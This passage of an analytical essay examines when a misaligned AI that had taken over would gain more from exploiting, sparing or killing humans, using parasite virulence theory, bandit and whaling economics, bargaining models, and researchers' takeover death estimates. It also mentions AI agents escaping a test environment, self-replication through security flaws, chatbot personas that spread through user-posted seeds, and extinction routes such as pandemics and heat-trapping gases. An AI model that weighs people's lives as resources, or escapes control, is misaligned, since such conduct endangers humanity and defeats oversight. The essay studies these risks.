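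This formula has nearly the same form as the formula for R0. The yearly benefit replaces new infections per day, and the discount rate replaces the rate at which infections end. A parasite loses little by killing a host that would soon have recovered or died anyway. Similarly, an AI loses little by killing people if it expects to lose their labour soon. A 5% chance each year that a rival would seize its workers would add about five percentage points to the AI's discount rate. In the example, this is enough to make the AI remove people rather than keep them, provided that the rival couldn't also take whatever the AI gained by removing them.

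Most parasites have no equivalent of the one-time gain, because they get nothing extra when the host dies. The exceptions are obligate killers such as *Pasteuria*.

Nobody knows what discount rate an AI would have. If it felt secure and didn't care when it achieved its goals, the rate might be close to zero, and then even a small yearly net benefit from people would outweigh a large one-time gain. But a patient AI could have a high discount rate if it had something better to invest in. Suppose its factories doubled every year. A factory today would then be worth two factories next year, so the discount rate would be 100%, and a benefit of 6 per year would be worth only 6 in total. To be worth keeping, people would have to become more useful almost as fast as the factories multiplied.

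The AI can also delay its decision. At a 5% discount rate, waiting a year to collect a gain of 100 loses it about 5, so it should wait as long as people bring in more than that each year. Suppose their net value starts at 6 a year and falls by 5% annually as robots improve. The AI does better to keep them for four years and remove them in the fifth, when their net value drops below 5, than to remove them at once, even though keeping them forever is worth only 60. Killing people is irreversible, so the AI also has a reason to wait if it is unsure how useful they will be.

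### Bandits and whales

The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument about governments in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything a village has, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who controls the village and expects to stay, does better to take a regular share and leave people a reason to keep producing. He also gains by protecting them from other bandits. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, whose subjects preferred his regular taxes to the raids of roving bandits.

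Olson added that a ruler who expects to lose power soon has the same incentives as a roving bandit. Such a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes he could still collect from it. This is the comparison in the inequality, with an expected fall from power in place of a high discount rate.

The number of AIs matters for the same reason. If several AIs exploited the same people and none could keep the others away, even a patient one would be in the position of a roving bandit, because the others could take whatever it spared. Competition between strains inside a single host can favour more harmful parasites in much the same way.

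Olson's argument leaves out the possibility that a bandit could profit by killing people, because his bandit has nothing to gain from an empty village. In *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark considered a case where killing is profitable. Hunters who compete for the same whales may wipe them out, because a whale that one crew spares will go to another. Clark showed that even a sole owner may make the most money by killing all the whales, if the discount rate is far enough above the fastest rate at which the population can grow and if even the last whales are worth more than they cost to catch.

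For example, suppose the whales multiply by at most 3% per year while other investments return 15%. Whales worth $100 today will be worth at most $103 next year, but an owner who kills them and invests the $100 will have $115. The second condition may save some of the whales, because the last few are hard to find.

Both conditions have counterparts for an AI. The last human survivors might be hiding in places so remote that hunting them would use more resources than it gained. Growth in people's value to the AI would also favour keeping them, as growth in the whale population favours keeping whales. If people's net value rises at a rate *g* each year, (*v* − *c*)/*r* becomes (*v* − *c*)/(*r* − *g*), as long as *r* is larger than *g*. With growth of 5%, people would be worth 120 even at a discount rate of 10%, and the AI in the example would keep them. This leaves open what people could supply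 that would be worth that much.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that present AI systems have only narrow, temporary targets and no interests of their own, and that without instructions they would sit idle forever. He would therefore reject the idea of an AI that weighs up its future. One reader replied that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that this period doubles roughly every seven months. Another pointed to an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The inequality requires only that an AI pursue some goal over many years and compare ways of achieving it, not that it have a survival instinct or a sense of self. An AI whose task ended within the hour would have no use for a workforce next year and probably no reason to take over.

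### Whether AI evolves

The theory of parasites could apply more directly to AI if AI systems were evolving. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they will be. The biologist Richard Lewontin proposed that natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how well they spread. AI systems vary, developers copy features from successful ones, and companies drop systems that don't sell.

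Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend harm. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), he adds that people will come to depend on the AI systems they are least likely to turn off.

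In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs do too. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many puppies they have, yet most are friendly because people decide which dogs breed. Boudry and Friederich think AI is domesticated in the same sense. Developers decide which models to build and release, and they want helpful, obedient ones. If chatbots encourage suicide, companies hurry to change them.

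They also argue that AI development is only marginally Darwinian. In typical natural selection, small random changes pass from parent to offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose, with some idea of what will happen, and borrow ideas from competitors. If AI systems took over the design work, they would plan their changes too, so the process would become no more Darwinian. An AI that designs its successors is therefore even less like a parasite than one that people design.

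Market competition does not necessarily make products dangerous, either. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, a competitive industry that became much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. But competition can improve safety only where buyers can tell which products are safe. Plane crashes are widely reported, but customers may never find out that an AI has deceived them.

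The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises their case. Farmers bred cattle and crops for traits that didn't affect whether farmers could control them, but developers select AI for intelligence, which may help it deceive people and escape control. Imperfect controls will also favour systems that can evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The AI wouldn't have to be very clever, since even the rabies virus can manipulate mammals.

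Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that developers have spent decades selecting chess programs for playing strength without making them any harder to control. This reply is weak because a chess program has no opportunity to deceive its owner, while an AI that handles a company's accounts does. Boudry is more convincing when he argues that selection by many developers with different aims isn't blind. Thousands of independent breeders produced the different dog breeds, and an AI designed to be addictive reflects its designer's wish for profit.

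Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also argue, in *Reply to Boudry*, that developers can only test how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour, without understanding genetics. But a breeder who misjudges a dog will usually find out after a few bites, whereas millions of copies of an AI that share a flaw may all fail at once.

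Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous and that it hasn't started yet. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security flaws, but say that this ability did not evolve. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that people will at first decide which systems get computing power, and therefore which lineages grow.

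*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection can change how AI behaves even when no one intends the change. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They all ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent earned 100 units of currency for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each mistake, while in the other they paid one unit for every token (a fragment of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

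Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for text. The agents never learned the rules or how well they had done, so they couldn't have been planning. Without any selection, accuracy drifted from 38% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance. The rewording itself may therefore explain some of the rise in the first market, but it can't explain the fall in the second.

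No one had rewarded wrong answers, but the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its working, so selection for short answers also produced wrong ones. Harm to a host can also evolve as a by-product of selection for faster spread. The experiment is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection, because the researchers chose the payment rules. Real customers would also stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten, though they might not notice mistakes in work that was harder to check.

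Neither kind of selection would give an AI a parasite's restraint. Breeding favours whatever developers and customers reward, and blind selection would favour whatever made AI systems spread. A system that spread by using up resources people need could do very well until the people were gone, and there would be no other human population in which a gentler system could overtake it.

### Chatbot personas that spread

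Parasitology has one direct application to existing AI systems. Adele Lopez documented what she called spiral personas, characters that chatbots adopted in long conversations and that often talked about spirals and AI rights. These personas encouraged users to post "seeds", pieces of text that could bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Most cases involved OpenAI's GPT-4o after an update to its memory.

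If this is parasitism, the pattern of text passed between people and chatbots is probably a better candidate for the parasite than the persona is. The pattern moves between them much as a virus moves between cells, and the persona is more like a symptom. Even if the persona were kind to its user and sincere, the pattern could still spread by harming people.

This view led to several predictions for roughly the end of 2026:

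- Personas would split into distinct strains, each suited to one way of spreading. Some would form long relationships with their users, while others would burn out quickly.
- Features that help a persona spread, such as asking to be continued, would persist. Decorative ones, such as spirals, would change.
- If companies tried to suppress the personas, subtler ones would appear within months.
- The harm would become more uneven. Strains that relied on people to spread them would become milder, and strains that didn't might become harsher.

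The first prediction was the easiest to prove wrong. If the personas all still looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

Critics object that the theory describes the wrong kind of parasitism. Language models don't reproduce with small errors, as organisms do. Companies train them and then make exact copies. An evolutionary parasite exploits its host because its ancestors left more descendants that way, and it can't decide to stop. An economic parasite is an agent that exploits others because this serves its goals, and it will stop when something else works better. Predicting what it will do therefore requires knowing its goals and alternatives, whereas to predict an evolutionary parasite's behavior, one should look at which variants are spreading and ignore any goals they state.

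Defenders of the evolutionary view reply that reasoning and selection often work together. People discovered safe ways to prepare food long before anyone knew why they worked, because groups copied whatever seemed to help. An AI might likewise think of ways to spread, while selection determined which of them lasted. This is plausible for chatbot personas, which many people copy and alter, but less so for an AI deciding what to do with humanity, because selection needs many attempts and there is only one humanity. An AI that exploited people after a takeover would be a parasite in the economic sense.

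So far the personas seem to have become rarer rather than more varied. Only about half of the early cases checked in December 2025 were still active. A moderator of an online forum about AI risk had the impression that the forum was receiving a third to a half as many posts of this kind as before. New cases also seem to have stopped appearing in large numbers when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. One explanation is that the behaviour came from training GPT-4o to please its users, and that the posted seeds did little to spread it.

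This evidence is thin, and no one seems to have published a systematic count. It doesn't refute the predictions, because they assumed that the personas would keep spreading, and a small population has few generations in which to split into strains. But the decline shows how much the personas depended on one company's decisions. They were in a similar position to the trout virus on farms where the owners kill all the fish after an outbreak.

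### Whether nature usually settles into harmless arrangements

A more optimistic argument from biology is based on how species generally treat each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves, in turn, catch rodents more easily there. People protect bees because they pollinate crops, usually swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and ignore most plankton. Cooperation, avoidance and indifference are far more common than extermination, so, on this argument, they are also the most likely outcomes between people and a misaligned AI.

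Boudry makes a narrower version of this argument: parasites almost never kill off their host populations. A reader of Boudry went further and suggested that an AI closely tied to humans would face selection against virulence. This is the old avirulence hypothesis, and the virus in farmed trout counts against it.

Counts of relationships in nature are biased because they include only the ones that survived. Suppose that 100 pairs of species come into contact and that in each century one species wipes out the other in 10% of the remaining pairs. After ten centuries, about 35 pairs are left. A biologist who surveyed them would find 35 peaceful relationships and no exterminations, although about 65 pairs had ended in extinction.

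A fairer test would follow relationships from the beginning. Researchers have done this with some parasites that jumped to new hosts. Myxoma virus in Australia's rabbits and the bacterium in North America's house finches both caused devastating epidemics, but neither wiped out its host. This supports Boudry's claim, though it doesn't suggest that new relationships are usually harmless. This sample is instead biased toward harmful jumps, because scientists are more likely to study a jump that causes an epidemic than one that nobody notices.

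Even if parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, the reason may not apply to an AI. As hosts die, the parasite has more trouble reaching the survivors, so an epidemic usually fades before it kills every host. This limits a parasite less if it can keep multiplying in a second species. An AI that ran on solar power and robots could similarly keep operating as people died, and unlike any parasite, it could deliberately search for the survivors.

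The closest precedent is what humans, the most capable planners so far, have done to other animals. Boudry acknowledges that our ancestors drove several large mammals to extinction, but says that those animals were much less intelligent than their hunters and that people would have friendly AI systems to defend them. Such systems might help prevent a takeover, but if one succeeded anyway, they would already have lost. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock now make up more than 96% of total mammal weight. By weight, most non-human mammals are animals that people keep because they are useful.

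An AI far more capable than any animal would find it easier to exterminate people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them. According to the optimistic argument, greater ability therefore needn't change how often each occurs. That depends on the effort each takes falling by the same proportion, and there is no reason why it should. Better technology might cut the effort of killing people to a tenth, but the effort of living alongside them only to a half. It could also reduce what people have to offer, as tractors did for horses.

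## When would an AI gain more from using humans than from killing them?

People still make, power and repair the hardware that AI runs on. Miners dig up high-purity quartz, factories turn it into silicon and then into chips, and electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists fit out the data centres. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US contractors who wire data centres, factories and offices added 80,600 jobs in the year to November 2026, while contractors who work on houses lost 27,800. Pay rose 6.7% at non-residential electrical contractors in the year to early 2026, against 2.6% at residential ones, the widest gap since at least 2000. Data centre developers also pay for workers' travel, meals and housing, because labour costs them little compared with what a working data centre can earn.

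An AI that killed everyone today would lose all of this labour, and its computers would stop once the power stations failed. How long people stay useful to AI depends mostly on how soon machines can do the physical work.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could survive and grow without any humans. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that such a population would need robots to maintain its power stations, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings. It would also have to find new sources of energy and materials as old ones ran out.

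An AI that could run power stations with robots would still depend on people while people were the ones running them. Cotra expects the gap between AI being able to replace people and actually replacing them to last a couple of years at most, because AI companies and chip makers have strong reasons to automate their own work. In January 2026, she thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

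The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main doubts are about robots' bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, as self-driving cars were, and that AI progress will fix this.

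Repairs could matter more than dexterity. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who earns $30 an hour. But if its elbow motor wore out every week, as in one of Lee's examples, the robot would save about $5,000 in wages between repairs, and it would never pay for itself if each repair cost more than that.

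Lee also thinks that AI would lack knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rediscover it by trial and error. Her second point is more relevant to a takeover, since the AI might no longer have the workers' cooperation.

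Recent figures on robots give each side some support. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. But most of these machines are still in laboratories and showrooms, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). The robots that do useful work are mostly specialised. Five million robots now work in factories, according to *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (Euronews, 2026). Lee expects this pattern to continue, with robots doing 95–99% of a job and a person doing the rest.

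Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. The world would first have to build factories and make many more precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output then doubled every year from the lowest figure, the total number built would pass 50 million during 2035.

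That is roughly Cotra's timescale, so the number of robots may not be the main obstacle. She and Lee disagree mostly about when robots will be good enough and how often they will break. Factories that made ten million humanoids a year would also take about 40,000 construction workers to build and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run, unless robots took over some of that work.

### Ruling people before replacing them

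An AI wouldn't have to be self-sufficient to take over. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Lee agrees that this could work in principle. He imagines a society where an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and get exact instructions through earpieces. This might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything humans do at a reasonable cost, though he doesn't think people would put up with it.

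Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such an AI would need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, but she thinks a future AI with millions of robots might need only thousands. Lee thinks it would need far more, because a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile to fix what the robots can't. There are similar jobs all over the world, such as climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables.

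People could become more useful to AI before they become less useful. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect a period in which AI directs human manual labour, because thinking is easier to automate than physical work. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better-run firms might triple output, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double output again. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that an AI that took over early in this period would have a strong reason to keep people alive.

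The period in which an AI would gain more from using humans than from killing them might be short. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might double in about a year once robots could build more robots without human help, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. An AI that could invest in such robots would place little value on human labour it expected to receive many years later.

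Even a self-sufficient AI could lose a lot by killing everyone. In another post, Planned Obsolescence measures how much an industry depends on people by the output it would lose without them. The industry reaches *adequacy* when that loss first falls below 100%, and *parity* when losing the AI would first do more damage than losing the people. At *supremacy*, removing people would increase output, as in chess, where a computer now plays better without a human partner.

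An AI that is only just self-sufficient has reached adequacy in producing AI, but not supremacy. Suppose it could produce 5% of its usual output without people. If it killed everyone and its output then doubled every year, it would need more than four years to recover its original output. It might accept that delay if it feared losing a war, but otherwise it would do better to keep people until it needed them less.

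### Mohseni's bargaining model

Mohseni's model of relations between humans and AI shows how much less. As before, humans receive a share *x* of all resources, and the AI keeps the rest. The AI's output is

κ(1 − *x*) if *x* is at least *x̄*

θκ(1 − *x*) if *x* is less than *x̄*

κ is the AI's capability, or how much it can produce from each unit of resources. The threshold *x̄* is the share humans must receive to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure running. If they receive less, the AI loses their help and can produce only a fraction θ of what it otherwise would. θ measures the AI's independence, and is 0 if the AI can do nothing without people and 1 if it doesn't need them.

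An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only if it gets more in return. It produces κ(1 − *x*) if it gives people a share *x* of the resources in exchange for their help, and κθ if it keeps everything and works without them. So it gains from the exchange only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. For example, an AI that could produce 70% of its full output without people would give them less than 30% of the resources.

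Humans need a share of more than *x_h* to be better off than they were before AI. They also need at least *x̄* to do the work. A deal can therefore leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x_h*)

where max(*x̄*, *x_h*) is the larger of the two shares.

This condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability, κ, because an AI that becomes a thousand times more capable gains a thousand times more from human help but can also produce a thousand times more alone. Greater capability makes such a deal impossible only if it also makes the AI more independent.

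Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible. The result depends on each side's bargaining power and on the disagreement point, which is what each side would get if bargaining failed. Mohseni writes the human disagreement point as (1 − δ) times the pre-AI payoff, where δ is the fraction that humans would lose.

### When exploitation pays

Suppose again that AI makes resources four times as productive for humans, so that humans need a quarter of all resources (*x_h* = 0.25) to match their pre-AI payoff of about 0.63. Suppose also that a tenth of all resources is enough to keep humans working (*x̄* = 0.1), and that a breakdown in bargaining would reduce their payoff to about 0.25, 60% below its pre-AI level (δ = 0.6).

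A fully dominant AI, with all the bargaining power, would give humans a tenth of all resources. They would accept as little as 7% to avoid a breakdown, but they couldn't do the work on so little. A tenth gives them a payoff of about 0.33, roughly half their payoff before AI. The AI keeps giving them this share until θ reaches 0.9, when it can produce as much alone as with human help.

The table compares this AI with one that has the same bargaining power as humans. When bargaining power is equal, the two sides agree on the share that maximises the product of their gains from a deal.

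| AI's independence (θ) | Most the AI would give up | Human share and payoff, equal power | Human share and payoff, dominant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 38% (0.78) | 10% (0.33) |
| 0.3 | 70% | 31% (0.71) | 10% (0.33) |
| 0.6 | 40% | 21% (0.57) | 10% (0.33) |
| 0.8 | 20% | 13% (0.41) | 10% (0.33) |
| 0.95 | 5% | no deal (0.25) | no deal (0.25) |

Above θ = 0.75, no deal could leave both sides better off than they would be without each other, because the AI would give up less than the quarter that humans need. But the AI still gains from human labour until θ reaches 0.9, so between 0.75 and 0.9 any deal exploits humans, however well they bargain. Below 0.75, humans could do better, but the dominant AI exploits them even if it depends on them completely. With equal bargaining power, humans fall below their pre-AI payoff once θ passes about 0.49.

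Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values for the model's parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but if the AI didn't care about humans, they got such a deal in only 37%. These results show how often bargaining power could stop humans from getting a good deal that was available, but the percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Mohseni chose.

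In this model, an AI gains from exploiting people because keeping them at work takes fewer resources than keeping them as well off as before. But if AI made resources 20 times as productive when people used them, people would need only 5% of the resources to match their old payoff. The tenth of resources that kept them working would then give them a payoff of 0.86, so even a dominant AI would leave them better off than before it existed.

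The model also makes human labour all or nothing. People who receive even slightly less than *x̄* contribute nothing, and people who receive more contribute no more than they would at *x̄*. Real workers might produce more if they were healthier or better educated. An AI might then gain by giving them more than the minimum, much as a parasite can gain by keeping its host alive for longer.

If bargaining breaks down, the AI need not kill anyone, and in the example humans survive with a payoff of 0.25. But the AI's side of the calculation also applies to killing. Even if the AI could kill everyone without losing any output and free all their resources, it would produce less than it could by using them, as long as θ was below 0.9. If it would lose a further 5% of its full output by fighting people, it would keep paying them until θ reached 0.95.

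This comparison covers only one period. An AI that expected a revolt might kill people while it still needed them, to avoid a greater loss later. It might also put off killing people it no longer needed, in case a robot factory failed.

Mohseni proves the condition for a mutually beneficial deal but assumes the trends that would eventually rule one out. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and gains bargaining power, and that humans would lose more in a conflict while the AI would lose less relative to its output. Mohseni gives reasons for these assumptions, but the assumptions don't follow from the model. If new tasks that only people could do kept appearing, θ might never reach 0.9. Mohseni also assumes that AI's goals are insatiable when showing that an AI with no need for people might have to care about them almost perfectly to leave them as well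 off as before.

### Comparative advantage and horses

Some economists would object that people can stay useful even if AI is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith argues this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post that he republished with clarifications in 2026. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by leaving a task to someone who is worse at it if you have a better use for your time.

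In Smith's example, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by running an AI engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same time. Running the AI doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so it is better to run the AI engineer and hire the human doctor, for a total of $2,200. Making computing cheaper doesn't change this as long as there isn't enough of it for every use.

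The argument requires a limit that applies to AI and not to people. Chips are such a limit because people don't run on them, but people and AI both need land and energy. Suppose the doctor's food and housing used land and energy that could instead produce $300 of AI work for every hour she spent with patients. She would then cost $100 an hour more than she produced, even though medicine would still be her comparative advantage. Smith accepts this exception and says it could make economic sense to starve people if AI's owners could turn energy directly into more computing power.

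He doubts that this will happen soon, because chips are hard to make. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of chips. He also expects governments to intervene if data centres take too much land and energy. After a takeover, chips could still be hard to make, at least until AI found easier ways to make them, but no human government would have the power to intervene.

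Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, which means θ is below 1. The AI gains from keeping them only if what they add outweighs the resources needed to keep them at work. At θ = 0.95 in the example above, humans would still add 5% to the AI's output, but keeping them at work would take 10% of its resources. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a decent living. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a handful of leftover tasks and still earn a fraction of what they do now.

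Horses are the usual example of workers who lost their value. When motor vehicles arrived, horses were still good at pulling things, and their food had become cheaper. But they needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and that land and labor had more profitable uses. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared. Those that remain are largely for entertainment, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*.

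The comparison with horses shows that a comparative advantage can't protect a worker whose upkeep costs too much. It is less useful for predicting how an AI would treat people because, unlike horses, people can strike, sabotage machines and organise a revolt. This gives them bargaining power, but it also gives an AI an extra reason to get rid of them.

People's value could also fall suddenly. Smith describes an economic model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which human labour remains a valuable complement to machines until machines take over the last task. Wages then drop sharply, though not to zero. If something similar happened after a takeover, people who had been very valuable to the AI could, within a year, become hardly worth the resources needed to feed them.

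### Who would keep their leverage

An AI may need human labour without needing any particular humans. Suppose it can't run without copper but can get it from either of two equally good mining regions. Each region would have a payoff of 0.25 without a deal. If one asks for 0.50, the other can win the contract by asking for 0.45. The first can then ask for 0.40, and so on, until neither gets much more than 0.25. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the copper. To get more, the regions would have to act together, so that the AI couldn't buy from anyone else.

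If several AIs competed for the same workers, they would bid up the human share, but never above 1 − θ, because at that point the winning AI would do just as well without people. Copies of a single model might not compete, since they could bargain as one party.

American electricians are doing well at present because data centres need them and they are scarce. AI-directed labour could end that shortage. If an AI could talk anyone through wiring a building over an earpiece, it could replace a striking electrician with almost anyone else. Davidson and Hadshar mention that wages might become more equal for this reason. AI instructions could therefore make workers far more productive but also take away their leverage.

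In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls the chips and other supplies that an AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. When θ is just 0.5, the other 95% stay better off only if the AI cares about them a good deal. The difference comes from assuming that they have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a conflict, which could be true if, for example, they are easy to replace.

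An AI's need for some people also isn't a direct reason to keep everyone alive. If it needed tens of millions, including the farmers and doctors who keep the technicians alive, they would be at most about one per cent of humanity. The AI might exploit them and neglect or kill the rest. But killing workers' families would give the workers a strong motive for sabotage, so the AI might have to keep alive many more people than it needed for their work.

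Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI depends on as the number falls. She warns that once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small number of willing or coerced helpers could be enough to support a takeover. Those people would have great leverage if they acted together, but an AI could bribe, threaten or guard them far more easily than it could tens of millions.

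## Would an AI with no use for humans let them live?

A parasite gains by sparing its host only while it needs the host alive. If an AI could do everything without people, the yearly value of human work, *v* in the earlier inequality, would be zero, and the theory of virulence would no longer predict any restraint.

People might still survive if the AI wanted them alive for some other reason. Let *w* be the value it places on this each year. The AI then does better to keep them if

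*w* > *c* + *rG*

where *c* is what people cost it each year, *r* is its discount rate and *G* is its one-time gain from killing them. With the earlier numbers (*c* = 4, *r* = 5% and *G* = 100), *w* would have to be more than 9. A perfectly patient AI, with *r* at zero, would only have to value people at more than 4. The AI might also ignore people it didn't value at all, if killing them would be more trouble than putting up with them.

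### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that a takeover would kill about half of all people, with a 25% chance of extinction. This is his own judgement, published in what he called "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He counts people as dead if an AI, without their consent, changes them into effectively different people or uploads them (scans their brains and runs them as software). He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

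Greenblatt considers three ways people might die. The AI might kill them to gain or keep power, its industry might destroy what they need to live, or the AI might want them dead. Industry contributes most to his estimate of extinction risk. Growing factories might boil the oceans or use up the living world for energy and materials, and he thinks this would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to prevent it.

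But preventing it would take few resources. The AI could keep people in shelters, even while it wrecked the rest of the planet. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Keeping the Earth habitable would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

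These losses are tiny only for an extremely patient AI. An AI with a yearly discount rate *r* loses about *r*/12 of everything it hopes to gain if it waits a month. At 5%, that is 0.4%, or about four million times one billionth. To lose only one billionth, the AI would need a yearly discount rate of about one in 80 million. Greenblatt allows for impatient AIs, but points out that they would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

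He gives two other reasons why a slight motive to save people might not be enough. Several AIs might be racing to expand, so any one of them would lose a lot by slowing down. Or an AI might never get round to it, just as humans and their organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work.

Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive fails at about 20%. He therefore starts from a roughly 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 68%). He raises this a little because he sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, and because the AI might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

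| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die in expectation |
| Active hostility | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that expansion doesn't kill everyone. Together, the three causes give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to about half.

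The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would care even a little about humans. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%. At 12.5%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to save humans falls from about 70% to 10%.

### Deaths in the takeover

Greenblatt is least sure about how many people the takeover itself would kill, and says it could be most of humanity or almost nobody. He expects a weaker AI to kill more people, because it would have more trouble securing victory without killing them. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and having more rogue AIs would make it more likely that one of them stood to gain from something like a pandemic. But an AI might spare people to keep human allies. Human coups are often fairly bloodless, though this is only mildly reassuring, because a general who seizes a country usually wants a population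 to rule over.

Killing most people is much easier than killing everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes how his team looked for ways an AI could cause extinction. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team's other plausible method was to release a few hundred million tonnes of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, which could make the planet uninhabitable.

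Vermeer's team thought that an AI would fail to cause human extinction unless it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary weapons or factories, got people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep operating after society collapsed. This supports Greenblatt's view that a takeover could kill a great many people without causing extinction.

Vermeer also says that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. But his team studied war, disease and climate change in a world where people could still notice and resist, so his conclusion may not rule out Greenblatt's industrial route. After a takeover, an AI would not have to hide its factories from international monitors or persuade anyone to run them. If the factories heated the planet enough, everyone would die whether or not the AI intended it.

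### Why low cost may not be enough

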